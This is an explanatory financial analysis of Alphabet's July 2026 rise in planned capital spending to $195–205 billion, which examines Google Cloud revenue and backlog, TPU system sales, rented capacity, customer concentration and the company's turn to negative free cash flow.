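# Alphabet's July 2026 increase in capital spending to $195–205 billion

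## What Alphabet announced in July 2026

Alphabet, the parent company of Google, earns most of its revenue from advertising, chiefly on Google Search and YouTube. A fast-growing part comes from Google Cloud, which sells computing power, software and AI models to other businesses. All of these products now use AI, which needs large data centres full of specialised chips. On 22 July 2026, with its second-quarter results, Alphabet (2026) raised its planned capital spending for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year, but free cash flow had turned negative, and the shares fell 7% the next day, as Capital Brief (2026) reported.

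Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on things it will use for years. Alphabet reports it in its cash-flow statement as "purchases of property and equipment", mainly servers, data centres and networks. The new range is guidance, a public forecast that the company may revise and need not meet. Investors compare guidance with the consensus, the average of analysts' published forecasts. Before the July results, the consensus for Alphabet's 2026 capex was roughly $186–188 billion. *Alphabet postQ* (Sourav Kataria, 2026), a note for the data company S&P Global, puts it at $187.8 billion, about $7 billion below the bottom of the new range.

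Alphabet's capex in the second quarter was $44.9 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported this as just above the expected $44.8 billion, while Kataria has it slightly below consensus. Consensus figures differ because each data company averages a different set of analysts. The difference here is too small to matter, and the main news that day was the plan for the full year.

### The reason Alphabet gave

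Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, attributed the increase mainly to "an acceleration in the delivery of capacity to meet growing demand". Taken literally, this means that servers and buildings are arriving sooner than planned, so some of the extra $15 billion may be 2027 spending brought forward. Ashkenazi also repeated a forecast from April that capex would rise "significantly" in 2027, which suggests that timing doesn't explain the whole increase. She gave no breakdown of the increase and no figure for 2027.

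Demand is the other half of the explanation. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2026) described the company as "supply constrained" and took this as a sign of momentum. Alphabet had been reporting a shortage for at least a year. In July 2025 Ashkenazi expected supply to stay tight going into 2026, and by October she expected it to stay tight throughout 2026. In July 2026 she said capacity had grown a great deal over three years but demand still exceeded it.

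Outsiders cannot check a shortage of this kind directly, and "demand" here includes Alphabet's own needs as well as those of paying customers. Asked how Alphabet allocates its scarce computing power, Pichai said that it starts with what its own researchers need to develop the most advanced AI models, followed by the needs of Search, YouTube and the cloud business. If the shortage exists partly because Alphabet's researchers want more computing power, it is weaker evidence of future sales than a shortage caused by customer demand alone.

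Alphabet also said it would rent more computing power from other companies in the third quarter, until its own data centres are ready. Ashkenazi warned that this would put modest pressure on profit margins. Pichai defended the approach, saying that an expensive deal lasting about six months can be worth it if it secures a customer for many years. Because the cost of renting shows up in margins rather than in capital spending, the capital spending figure probably understates what Alphabet is paying for computing in 2026.

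### How the plan grew

The July increase followed several others. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025), and planned early on to spend $75 billion in 2025. Ashkenazi raised that figure in Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025) and again in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). Alphabet spent $91.4 billion that year, 22% more than the early plan. She gave the first range for 2026, roughly double what Alphabet spent in 2025, in the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February.

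| Date | Year covered | Capex | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2025 | $75 billion (plan) | |
| July 2025 | 2025 | $85 billion (plan) | More servers, timing of deliveries, faster construction |
| October 2025 | 2025 | $91–93 billion (plan) | Cloud demand and growth opportunities across the company |
| February 2026 | 2025 | $91.4 billion (outcome) | |
| February 2026 | 2026 | $175–185 billion (plan) | AI computing for research, Google's own services and cloud customers |
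| April 2026 | 2026 | $180–190 billion (plan) | Purchase of Intersect |
| July 2026 | 2026 | $195–205 billion (plan) | Faster delivery of capacity |
| October 2026 | 2026 | $195–205 billion (plan) | Range unchanged |

Alphabet had also raised the range in April, by $5 billion. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi said the range now included investment related to Intersect, a developer of energy and data-centre projects that Alphabet had finished buying in March. She named no other cause, so by her account the whole increase came from the acquisition. That would make July the first time in 2026 that Alphabet raised planned capital spending for its existing business.

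Alphabet's February forecast surprised analysts much more than its July forecast. IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026) gives two averages of analysts' forecasts from just before the February announcement, $115.26 billion from the data company LSEG and $119.5 billion from Bloomberg. The midpoint of Alphabet's February range was $180 billion, at least 50% above both averages. The midpoint of the July range was only 6–7% above consensus. By Kataria's count, analysts then raised their forecasts for the year by 7.5%, which works out to about $202 billion, within Alphabet's new range. They were mostly following the company, so their average is a poor independent check on how much it will spend.

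The table's two-year record is too short to show that Alphabet always spends more than it first plans, and in October 2026 the company left the range unchanged. Capex was $35.7 billion in the first quarter, $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third, the last figure from EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026), for a total of $132 billion. To land inside the range, Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, more than it spent in all of 2024.

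Spending above or below the forecast range would not necessarily mean that Alphabet had changed its plans. Ashkenazi said in February that the availability of supplies, the price of components and the timing of payments can all change the reported figure. Higher prices for chips or memory also raise Alphabet's capex without adding computing power, and the company does not publish how much of each increase comes from prices.

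### What the money buys

Most of Alphabet's capex goes on what it calls technical infrastructure. In the second quarter of 2026, about 60% of that part went on servers and the other 40% on data centres and networking equipment. Those shares of the quarter's total capex would be $27 billion for servers and $18 billion for data centres and networking, but the actual amounts were a little lower because some capex falls outside technical infrastructure.

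Kataria applies the same split to the full-year plan. Ashkenazi gave it only for the quarter, but extending it is a fair guess because she had reported about 60% for servers and 40% for everything else in each of the previous three quarters. In the second quarter of 2025, the share for servers was closer to two-thirds. The mix affects later profits because servers, the larger part of what Alphabet is buying, normally have to be replaced much sooner than buildings.

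Many of the servers contain Alphabet's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and others contain Nvidia chips. Since the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet has also delivered complete TPU systems to customers who run them in their own data centres. Alphabet holds these systems as inventory until it sells them, so the cost of building them reduces its operating cash flow and is not included in the $195–205 billion of capex.

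In February Ashkenazi said that equipment would support the development of new models at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and improve Google's own services and the performance of their advertising. It would also meet demand from cloud customers and support some smaller ventures. Alphabet has not said how much goes to each use, which makes the return hard to measure. Cloud customers' payments for computing appear as cloud revenue. But when the same kind of server handles a Google Search query, any gain comes through advertising, and nobody outside the company can separate it from other causes of advertising growth.

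### How the spending reaches the accounts

Capital expenditure (capex) affects cash immediately but profit only slowly. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before capex, and free cash flow is what remains after it. In 2025, Alphabet had operating cash flow of $164.7 billion and capex of $91.4 billion, which left free cash flow of $73.3 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, operating cash flow was $45.8 billion and capex was $35.7 billion, which left $10.1 billion. Alphabet uses its free cash flow for dividends, share buybacks and acquisitions.

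Capital spending reduces profit gradually, through depreciation. This yearly charge spreads an asset's price over its useful life, which is the number of years the company expects to use it. For example, a server that costs $60,000 and has a useful life of six years reduces profit by $10,000 in each of those years. Alphabet's depreciation was $21.1 billion in 2025, up 38% from $15.3 billion in 2024. Its capex in 2025 was more than four times its depreciation, so most of the cost of that year's purchases has yet to be deducted from profit. Profit therefore understates the cost of the spending during a building boom. Free cash flow has the opposite problem, because it deducts the full price of a new data centre before the building has earned anything.

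### Alphabet among the hyperscalers

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are the four largest spenders among the hyperscalers, companies that run computing at very large scale. Some counts add Oracle. Before the July results, the four planned to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, and the top of Alphabet's old range was about a quarter of that. Alphabet's increase alone would raise that maximum to about $740 billion.

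The combined figure matters to Alphabet because the return on its data centres depends partly on what Amazon and Microsoft decide to do. Ashkenazi described the whole industry as short of supply, and while that lasts, a company that gets its data centres running early can fill them. But the other companies are building too, and if demand grows more slowly than they all expect, they will all have spare capacity at the same time and customers will be able to bargain.

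### The question of the return

On the July call, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked Pichai how his view of the return on invested capital from generative AI had changed over the past year. Return on invested capital is yearly profit as a share of the money invested. Pichai replied that the company had, if anything, become more optimistic, and that the technology was still at a very early stage. Ashkenazi said Alphabet would keep investing as long as it saw attractive returns. Neither gave a figure. Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* (2026) argued that returns were already visible in the growth of the cloud and advertising businesses, and that investors should look at those instead of worrying about capex.

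Growth in sales does not by itself show that the spending is worthwhile. The new assets have to earn back their price and running costs, including a great deal of electricity, plus at least what investors could have earned by investing elsewhere. Pichai pointed out in July 2025 that extra investment pays off only in later years, so the cloud sales of 2026 come largely from equipment that Alphabet bought earlier, when it was spending far less.

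Investors therefore have to judge from partial evidence whether the $195–205 billion will earn more than it costs. Cloud sales and signed contracts show how much outside customers will pay for the capacity, but they exclude what Google uses itself. Cash flow shows how much of the construction Alphabet can fund from its own business, and depreciation shows how much extra income the new assets must bring in each year before they add to profit. Alphabet's share and bond prices reflect what shareholders and lenders expect. Brokers and researchers have also tried to calculate the return directly, which requires assumptions about sales several years ahead.

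## Cloud sales and orders as evidence of demand

Google Cloud's sales are the clearest evidence of demand for computing from the new data centres, because outside customers pay for it directly. Alphabet reported that Google Cloud's revenue was $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 82% from a year earlier. Operating income, which is profit after running costs and depreciation but before interest and tax, rose from $2.8 billion to $8.8 billion over the same period. The operating margin, or operating income as a share of revenue, rose from 20.7% to 35.6%.

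The third quarter was stronger. Cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion and operating income reached $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Cloud's margin edged up to 36.2%, although some investors had worried that it peaked in the second quarter, according to Melissa Otto of S&P Global (cited in Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). The table adds two earlier quarters, from Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion* and from Capital Brief.

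| Quarter | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating income | Operating margin | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $15.2 billion | 34% | $3.6 billion | 23.7% | $155 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $20.0 billion | 63% | $6.6 billion | 33% | over $460 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $24.8 billion | 82% | $8.8 billion | 35.6% | $514 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | 36.2% | $561 billion |

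Profit matters as much as growth here, because a company can fill its data centres by charging too little. Google Cloud doesn't seem to be doing that, but it has been earning less on each added dollar of revenue. About 46 cents of each added dollar became operating income between the first and second quarters, and about 39 cents between the second and third. Two intervals are not much of a trend, but if the figure drops below 36 cents, the overall margin will start to fall.

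### How the backlog becomes revenue

Many cloud customers commit to spending a set amount over several years. If a bank commits to $500 million over five years, the whole sum enters Google Cloud's backlog when the bank signs. As Google delivers the computing, about $25 million a quarter leaves the backlog and becomes revenue. Customers that pay monthly for what they use, without a commitment, add to revenue but not to the backlog.

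Google Cloud's backlog rose by $47 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Ignoring cancellations and contract changes, that rise equals the value of new contracts minus the revenue recognised from existing ones. That revenue cannot have exceeded Cloud's total revenue of $30.7 billion, so Google Cloud signed between $47 billion and $78 billion of new contracts in three months.

In July, Ashkenazi expected just over half of the $514 billion in signed contracts to become revenue within 24 months. Half is $257 billion, or an average of about $32 billion a quarter, which is about 30% more than Cloud's quarterly revenue of $24.8 billion at the time.

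By October the backlog was $561 billion and the share that Alphabet expected to recognise within 24 months had risen to just over 55%, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call. That share is worth about $309 billion, or an average of $39 billion a quarter, 26% above third-quarter sales. The amount expected within two years rose by about $52 billion, more than the total backlog did, because Alphabet had signed more work and also expected to deliver a larger part of it soon.

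Deliveries will probably start below these averages and end above them, since Alphabet is still adding capacity. The averages also exclude new contracts and uncommitted usage, so they are not forecasts of total revenue. In July Pichai said that existing customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%. This may be a smaller addition to the signed amounts than it sounds, because a customer that uses up a five-year commitment in three years has brought spending forward, and adds to the total only if it then signs again.

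The signed contracts in Cloud's backlog could keep its sales above their present level for two years, but Cloud would need many more contracts to keep doubling its sales every year. When the revenue arrives also depends on how quickly Alphabet builds its data centres, because customers owe nothing for computing that Google has not yet delivered.

Another figure that circulated in October, $567.7 billion, is slightly larger than $561 billion, but it is the revenue backlog of the whole company. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reported it from Alphabet's quarterly filing with US regulators. A single customer, Crux AI, accounts for $16.8 billion of that total. Crux AI is a jointly owned AI infrastructure company in which Google holds less than half.

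### Sales of TPU systems

Google has delivered complete TPU systems to customers' own data centres since the second quarter. Selling a $120 million system adds to revenue only on delivery, when the full amount is recorded more or less at once, whereas renting out $120 million of computing over five years adds $6 million each quarter.

Ashkenazi said in July that the value of a sales agreement enters the cloud backlog when Google signs it, but that Google records the revenue only as it delivers the systems. She expected a relatively small part of the revenue from existing agreements to come in 2026, growing towards the end of the year, and the vast majority in 2027.

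Google made no such deliveries in 2025, so all TPU system sales in 2026 count as growth. In July Ashkenazi said that Cloud's growth had accelerated "meaningfully" even without these systems. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reported that in October Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, called the systems "a meaningful contributor" to growth and said that growth without them was "very, very strong". Kurian's phrase is less definite than Ashkenazi's, because very strong growth could still be slower than it was in July.

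Cloud's revenue a year earlier was $15.2 billion, so each $1 billion of TPU system sales adds between six and seven percentage points to its growth rate. If those sales exceeded about $3.1 billion in the third quarter, the rest of Cloud grew by less than 82%. Even with $5 billion of system sales, the rest would have grown by about 70%, which is still faster than all of Cloud grew in the first quarter.

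System sales are weak evidence of the return on Alphabet's capital spending, because that spending does not include the cost of the systems. Revenue from the sales will add to Cloud's growth in 2027, making the return on the data centres Alphabet has been building look higher than it is. A sale also brings in revenue only once, whereas a server that Alphabet keeps can earn rent for years.

### Renting capacity to keep customers

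If Alphabet is as short of capacity as it says, Cloud's quarterly revenue mostly reflects how much computing capacity it had running and what price it could charge. Growth of 103% would then show that customers bought all the capacity Cloud could offer, but not how much more they would have bought. Investors would want to know the size of that unmet demand when judging the next $200 billion of spending.

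Ashkenazi called renting from other companies a "bridging strategy", and Pichai argued that a costly short lease can secure a customer for years.

In an example with invented numbers, a customer signs a four-year contract at $100 million a month. Alphabet has no free capacity, so it rents some for $150 million a month and loses $300 million over the first six months. Then its own data centre opens and can serve the customer at a cost of $65 million a month, including depreciation. Alphabet earns $35 million a month over the remaining 42 months, or $1.47 billion, which leaves a profit of $1.17 billion on the whole contract, ignoring interest. Without the lease, the customer might have gone to Amazon or Microsoft, and Alphabet would have earned nothing.

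The profit depends heavily on the data centre opening on time. If Alphabet has to rent for 18 months instead of six, the profit falls to $150 million, and at about 20 months it disappears. The profit also depends on the customer staying. With a six-month rental, Alphabet needs almost nine months of service from its own data centre to recover what it lost on the lease, so Alphabet loses money if the customer stops paying after a year.

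Alphabet's best-known lease is with SpaceX, the rocket company, which also operates AI data centres. Its reported price is $920 million a month, or about $2.8 billion a quarter. If Cloud had carried this cost on top of its actual third-quarter results and charged customers exactly what the capacity cost, its operating income would have stayed at $11.1 billion, but its margin would have fallen from 36% to about 33% because revenue would have been higher. If customers had paid only two-thirds of the cost, as in the example above, the margin would have been about 31%. Cloud could afford that, but it is a large effect for one lease, and perhaps more than most people would call "modest" pressure.

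However, Alphabet may not use all of the SpaceX capacity for cloud customers. On the July call, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler brought up the deal as a way to release Google's own AI models faster. Pichai's defence of short leases was about very large cloud customers, so it would not apply to capacity that Google's researchers use, which would not bring in a cloud contract.

Cloud's margin rose in the third quarter despite the extra renting, so other gains in efficiency or price more than offset the pressure from it. In October Alphabet said it would again expand its use of third-party capacity in the fourth quarter, and again warned of pressure on Cloud's margin, according to 网易. This fits with continued strong demand, but also with Alphabet's own data centres opening later than customers need them. The invented example shows how quickly such a delay uses up the profit.

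### How many customers are behind the orders

A $561 billion backlog is safer if it comes from thousands of companies in different industries than if most of it comes from a few AI developers. Ashkenazi said in July that most of the backlog came from typical contracts for Google Cloud Platform, through which customers rent computing and use Google's models and databases. She said these contracts came from "a broad mix of customers". When Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how much of the backlog was for TPU systems, Ashkenazi replied that the vast majority was for Google Cloud Platform, but she did not give a share.

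That answer divides the backlog by type of contract rather than by customer. An AI developer that rents hundreds of thousands of TPUs in Google's data centres has a Google Cloud Platform contract, just like a supermarket chain that stores its sales records there. The backlog could therefore consist almost entirely of ordinary contracts and still depend on very few companies.

The growth of Cloud's backlog suggests that some contracts are enormous. The backlog rose from $155 billion in September 2025 to more than $460 billion in March 2026. Capital Brief reported that it nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, which means it grew by more than $200 billion in three months, or about ten times Cloud's $20 billion revenue for that quarter. That growth is much more likely to have come from a handful of very large deals than from thousands of banks and retailers signing up at once, though the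 totals cannot prove it.

There is also evidence that demand is broad. Kurian told investors in October that more than 2,600 customers had each processed at least 100 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, in the previous 12 months, up from just over 2,000 in July. Customers who were already using Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, in the third quarter of 2025 had more than quadrupled their spending a year later. Spending is better evidence than token counts, since token use can grow while the price per token falls. Haranas also quotes Kurian as saying that 18 Cloud products each bring in more than $1 billion a year. This is weaker evidence of breadth, because 18 products at $1 billion each would make up only about 15% of Cloud's sales at the third-quarter pace, and the figure doesn't show how the rest is distributed.

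Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and is partly owned by Alphabet, is probably Cloud's most important customer. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to one million of Google's TPUs, in a deal it valued at tens of billions of dollars. Alphabet has not published Anthropic's share of the backlog or of Cloud's growth, so outsiders cannot calculate how much Alphabet depends on Anthropic. A customer with a tenth of the backlog would account for $56 billion.

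Anthropic's ability to pay is easier to examine, because it filed financial details with US regulators on 2 November 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Revenue covered about 97% of operating costs that quarter, so Anthropic was mostly not relying on investors' money to pay its cloud bills. AI companies are commonly suspected of doing so, and some of their investors are the cloud providers themselves.

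Anthropic's future payments look less secure. The same filing shows that it has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure and not only with Google. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. Spread evenly over ten years, the commitments would come to $90 billion a year, and Anthropic has other costs to pay. It can meet them if it keeps growing quickly, but its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Anthropic also blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, the same kind Alphabet has been using to cover its own shortage.

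If a large customer failed to pay, Alphabet could rent the same servers to somebody else, perhaps at a higher price while demand exceeds supply. But an AI developer of Anthropic's size would be most likely to have trouble paying when businesses were cutting back on AI generally, and other cloud customers would then be cutting back too. The backlog would therefore protect Alphabet least during a general fall in AI demand, when Alphabet would most need the protection.

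Google has agreed to supply TPU systems to Crux AI, which will offer them to its own customers. The $16.8 billion contract is only about 3% of Alphabet's total backlog, but if Google signed it in the third quarter and counts it as cloud backlog, it made up more than a third of that quarter's increase. Crux AI still has to find companies that want the computing, so its order is a forecast of demand by a business that Google partly owns. Rijo also found $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees in the filing, under which Alphabet would pay for other companies' data centres and power equipment if the tenants could not. If a tenant is also a Google customer, Alphabet could lose the revenue and have to pay the rent.

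### From cloud profit to a return on capital

Cloud's margin excludes some of the cost of what Cloud sells. Customers pay for access to the Gemini models, but Alphabet reports much of the cost of the research behind them separately, under "Alphabet-level activities". That category had an operating loss of $5.8 billion in the second quarter, which Ashkenazi attributed to shared AI research and development.

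Cloud's share of this loss is a matter of judgement, since Search, YouTube and the Gemini app use the same models. If Cloud took a share in line with its revenue, about a fifth, its second-quarter margin would fall from 35.6% to about 31%. With half of the loss it would be 24%, and with all of it, 12%. Assigning all of the loss to Cloud is too harsh, but even the smallest of these adjustments removes at least most of the margin's gain since the first quarter. Cloud is clearly profitable under all of these assumptions, but less so than in its own accounts.

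Cloud's operating income rose by $2.3 billion from the second quarter to the third, but Alphabet's total fell from $40.8 billion to $40.6 billion, so the rest of the company earned about $2.5 billion less. Search's growth also slowed in the third quarter. Alphabet is buying servers for all of these businesses, and lower profit elsewhere can offset Cloud's gains, so Cloud's results alone are not enough to judge the return on that spending.

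Current sales don't show how the return on computing capacity bought in 2027 will compare with the return on earlier purchases, now that components cost more. When Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked about this on the July call, Pichai said that Alphabet takes higher costs into account when it sets prices, and that existing long-term customers were renewing with "exceptional demand". The renewals are useful evidence because they show that customers will keep paying for older equipment, but Pichai gave no renewal prices. 网易 reported that management went a little further in October, saying it expected the return on invested capital over the whole investment cycle to be significantly above the cost of that capital.

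A rough calculation shows how demanding that will be. Cloud's operating income in the third quarter was $7.5 billion higher than a year earlier, or $30 billion at a yearly rate. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was $91.4 billion. If the equipment bought that year had produced the whole gain, it would be earning about a third of its price each year after depreciation, an excellent return. The true return could be lower, because some of the gain came from TPU systems, rented capacity and older servers, or higher, because some of the 2025 equipment went to Search and research.

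Alphabet's capital spending for 2026 is about $200 billion. To earn a third of that each year, Alphabet would have to add about $66 billion to its annual operating income, while all of Cloud now earns about $44 billion a year. A 15% return would take an additional $30 billion a year, the same gain as in the past year. The backlog of signed contracts implies about $8 billion more revenue a quarter than Cloud had in the third quarter, which at a 39% profit margin would add around $12 billion a year in profit. The other $18 billion would have to come from contracts not yet signed, pay-as-you-go customers, and advertising.

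## How free cash flow turned negative

Google Cloud's profit kept rising in the second and third quarters of 2026, but Alphabet spent more cash than its business generated. In the second quarter, operating cash flow was $39.07 billion and capital spending was $44.92 billion, so free cash flow was about -$5.9 billion. In the same quarter of 2025, free cash flow was $5.3 billion, with operating cash flow of $27.75 billion and capital spending of $22.45 billion. Over that year, operating cash flow grew by 41% while capital spending doubled.

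Reuters called this Alphabet's "first cash burn on record" in a story published by BNN Bloomberg, *Alphabet’s cash burn raises alarm for Big Tech as AI spending climbs* (2026). *Alphabet Inc* (2026), an analysis based on the company's regulatory filings, supports that claim back to 2021. It shows positive free cash flow in each of the previous 21 quarters, with a low of $5.3 billion a year earlier.

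Free cash flow was worse in the third quarter, at about negative $9.1 billion. Alphabet generated $42.29 billion in operating cash flow and spent $51.36 billion on capex (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Wall Street had expected better free cash flow, according to Eastmoney's *谷歌Q3营收1276亿美元 AI烧钱更猛了 现金流亮红灯* (2026).

| Quarter | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Free cash flow, past 12 months |
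|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $27.7 billion | $22.4 billion | $5.3 billion | $66.7 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $48.4 billion | $24.0 billion | $24.5 billion | $73.6 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $52.4 billion | $27.9 billion | $24.6 billion | $73.3 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $45.8 billion | $35.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $64.4 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $39.1 billion | $44.9 billion | −$5.9 billion | $53.3 billion |
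| Q3 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $19.7 billion |

Operating cash flow varies a lot from quarter to quarter, partly because of when Alphabet pays its taxes and other large bills. Adding up free cash flow over 12 months smooths out this variation. The 12-month total fell from $53.3 billion to $19.7 billion in one quarter, because a quarter with free cash flow of $24.5 billion dropped out of the sum and one with minus $9.1 billion replaced it. The total is still positive only because of the fourth quarter of 2025, since free cash flow over the first nine months of 2026 was minus $4.8 billion.

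The two negative quarters had somewhat different causes. In the second quarter, operating cash flow was $11.3 billion higher than a year earlier, so the extra capex explains the whole decline in free cash flow. In the third quarter, capex was $27.4 billion higher than a year earlier, which accounts for about four-fifths of the decline. The rest came from operating cash flow, which was $6.1 billion lower even though operating income had risen 30%.

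### Why a record profit brought in so little cash

Alphabet reported net income of $112.2 billion for the second quarter, four times as much as a year earlier and about 19 times the cash it burned. Most of this profit came from a $99.0 billion gain on shares it owns in other companies. Many news reports instead used $98.0 billion, which is Alphabet's total non-operating income after interest and other items.

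Nearly all of the gain was unrealised, meaning the shares had risen in value but Alphabet hadn't sold them. Suppose Alphabet lists a stake in a private company at $10 billion in its accounts. Another investor then buys new shares in that company at three times the old price. Alphabet revalues its stake at $30 billion and reports a $20 billion gain, though it has received no cash. For companies listed on a stock exchange, Alphabet instead uses the market price at the end of each quarter.

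After tax, the gain added $77.1 billion to net income and $6.26 to earnings per share, according to the news site btw.media. Without it, net income would have been about $35 billion and earnings per share $2.85 instead of $9.11. The $2.85 is still 23% more than the $2.31 of a year earlier, which included a small gain of the same kind.

Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* that most of the gain came from those two holdings. SpaceX listed its shares in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, up from $400 billion a year before, and Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $965 billion. Alphabet did not say how much each contributed. SpaceX cannot have produced the whole gain, although the headline of Ortutay (2026), *Alphabet’s SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates*, credits only SpaceX. Google owned about 6%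 of SpaceX, a stake worth about $24 billion at the $400 billion valuation. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to US regulators, valued the SpaceX shares at $94.1 billion at the end of June. That is an increase of about $70 billion, some of which probably came before the second quarter. At least $29 billion of the gain must therefore have come from other holdings, presumably mainly Anthropic.

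The same filing attributes $77.4 billion of the gain to unlisted companies, $21.4 billion to listed and other shares, and $0.3 billion to shares Alphabet had sold. This breakdown doesn't show how much of the gain came from SpaceX, because SpaceX was unlisted for most of the quarter and part of its rise may be included in the $77.4 billion.

Alphabet can turn these gains into cash only by selling shares, and it could not freely sell its SpaceX stake in June. The restrictions were short-term for $80.0 billion of the shares but last into the third quarter of 2027 for the other $14.1 billion. Alphabet included the $80.0 billion in the $242.5 billion of "cash and marketable securities" it reported in July, so about a third of that total was SpaceX stock.

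A cash-flow statement starts with net income and removes everything that did not involve cash. Alphabet publishes its statement for the half-year, not for the second quarter alone.

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | $174.8 billion | $26.5 billion |
| Remove gains or add back losses on securities | −$135.8 billion | +$9.0 billion |
| Add back depreciation | +$13.6 billion | +$8.4 billion |
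| Add back pay in shares | +$14.7 billion | +$8.6 billion |
| Deferred tax and other items | +$30.7 billion | +$7.2 billion |
| Changes in inventory, unpaid bills and similar items | −$13.1 billion | −$17.4 billion |
| **Operating cash flow** | **$84.9 billion** | **$42.3 billion** |
| Capex | −$80.6 billion | −$51.4 billion |
| **Free cash flow** | **$4.3 billion** | **−$9.1 billion** |

Deferred tax is large in the first half because Alphabet subtracted tax on the share gains when calculating its profit but will not owe most of that tax until it sells the shares.

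In October, Alphabet instead reported an $8.7 billion loss on its equity holdings, which reduced earnings per share by 55 cents to $2.12. Technology analyst Luke Lango, quoted by Gerut, traced the loss to SpaceX and called it "accounting noise". Between the second and third quarters, net income fell by 76%, while operating cash flow rose by 8%. Without the second-quarter gain and the third-quarter loss, earnings per share would have fallen from $2.85 to $2.67, rather than from $9.11 to $2.12.

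Lango is right that we can learn little about the AI spending from the paper loss, but the same is true of the paper profit in July. Neither affected free cash flow.

### Inventory, receivables and taxes

Along with capex, an increase in working capital used cash. Working capital includes the money a company has tied up in unsold goods, bills its customers haven't paid, and advance payments to suppliers. It usually rises as a company grows, and the increase reduces operating cash flow.

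| Effect on cash | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −$7.7 billion | −$3.2 billion | −$11.0 billion |
| Receivables (unpaid customer bills) | −$6.9 billion | −$3.9 billion | −$10.8 billion |
| Income taxes | +$8.3 billion | −$3.7 billion | +$4.6 billion |
| Other assets | −$10.0 billion | −$7.8 billion | −$17.8 billion |
| Everything else | +$3.2 billion | +$1.2 billion | +$4.4 billion |
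| **Total** | **−$13.1 billion** | **−$17.4 billion** | **−$30.5 billion** |

Inventory has changed most, rising from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $10.0 billion in June and $13.3 billion in September. It consists mainly of TPU systems that Google is building for customers, along with devices such as Pixel phones. Alphabet doesn't publish the split, but inventory used only $0.6 billion of cash in the first half of 2025, before the company sold any TPU systems, so most of the increase is probably TPU hardware.

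*Alphabet Inc* reports that inventory rose by $6.7 billion in the second quarter alone. If inventory had stayed level and nothing else had changed, free cash flow would have been about $0.8 billion, instead of the cash burn Reuters reported. The same adjustment changes the nine-month figure from negative $4.8 billion to positive $6.2 billion.

Money spent on inventory should also come back much sooner than money spent on data centres. In August, Morgan Stanley's Brian Nowak assumed a gross margin of 30% on TPU systems, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. At that margin, the September inventory, which cost $13.3 billion to build, would sell for $19 billion if all of it were TPU systems. Nowak estimates 2027 sales of $84 billion, which implies hardware costs of about $59 billion, so the inventory would cover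 less than three months of sales. If the forecast is roughly right, Alphabet will need to keep a large and perhaps growing inventory, and will spend part of the cash from each delivery on building the next systems. There is also a risk of returns, since some customer agreements include options that Alphabet has to account for as rights of return.

Receivables grow with sales. A customer that receives $300 million of computing in September and pays in November adds to third-quarter revenue but not to third-quarter cash. This delay is normal for a growing business and would become worrying only if customers started paying late. There is no sign of that yet, since receivables grew by 10% in the first half of the year, from $62.9 billion to $69.2 billion, and second-quarter revenue was 24% higher than a year earlier.

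Taxes mostly affected the timing of cash flow. In the first half, Alphabet's tax bill grew faster than its tax payments, which raised operating cash flow by $8.3 billion. In the third quarter, payments partly caught up, which reduced it by $3.7 billion. The second-quarter cash burn would probably have been larger without the delayed payments, although the half-year figures don't show how much of the benefit fell in that quarter.

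In July, Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European antitrust fine over its Android phone software, after losing its last appeal. The fine was unrelated to AI, and without it third-quarter free cash flow would have been about minus $3.9 billion. Without the inventory build-up as well, it would have been close to zero. These adjustments help show what caused the decline, but an analyst who removes unusual payments should also remove unusual receipts, such as the $2.6 billion that customers' advance payments added in the third quarter.

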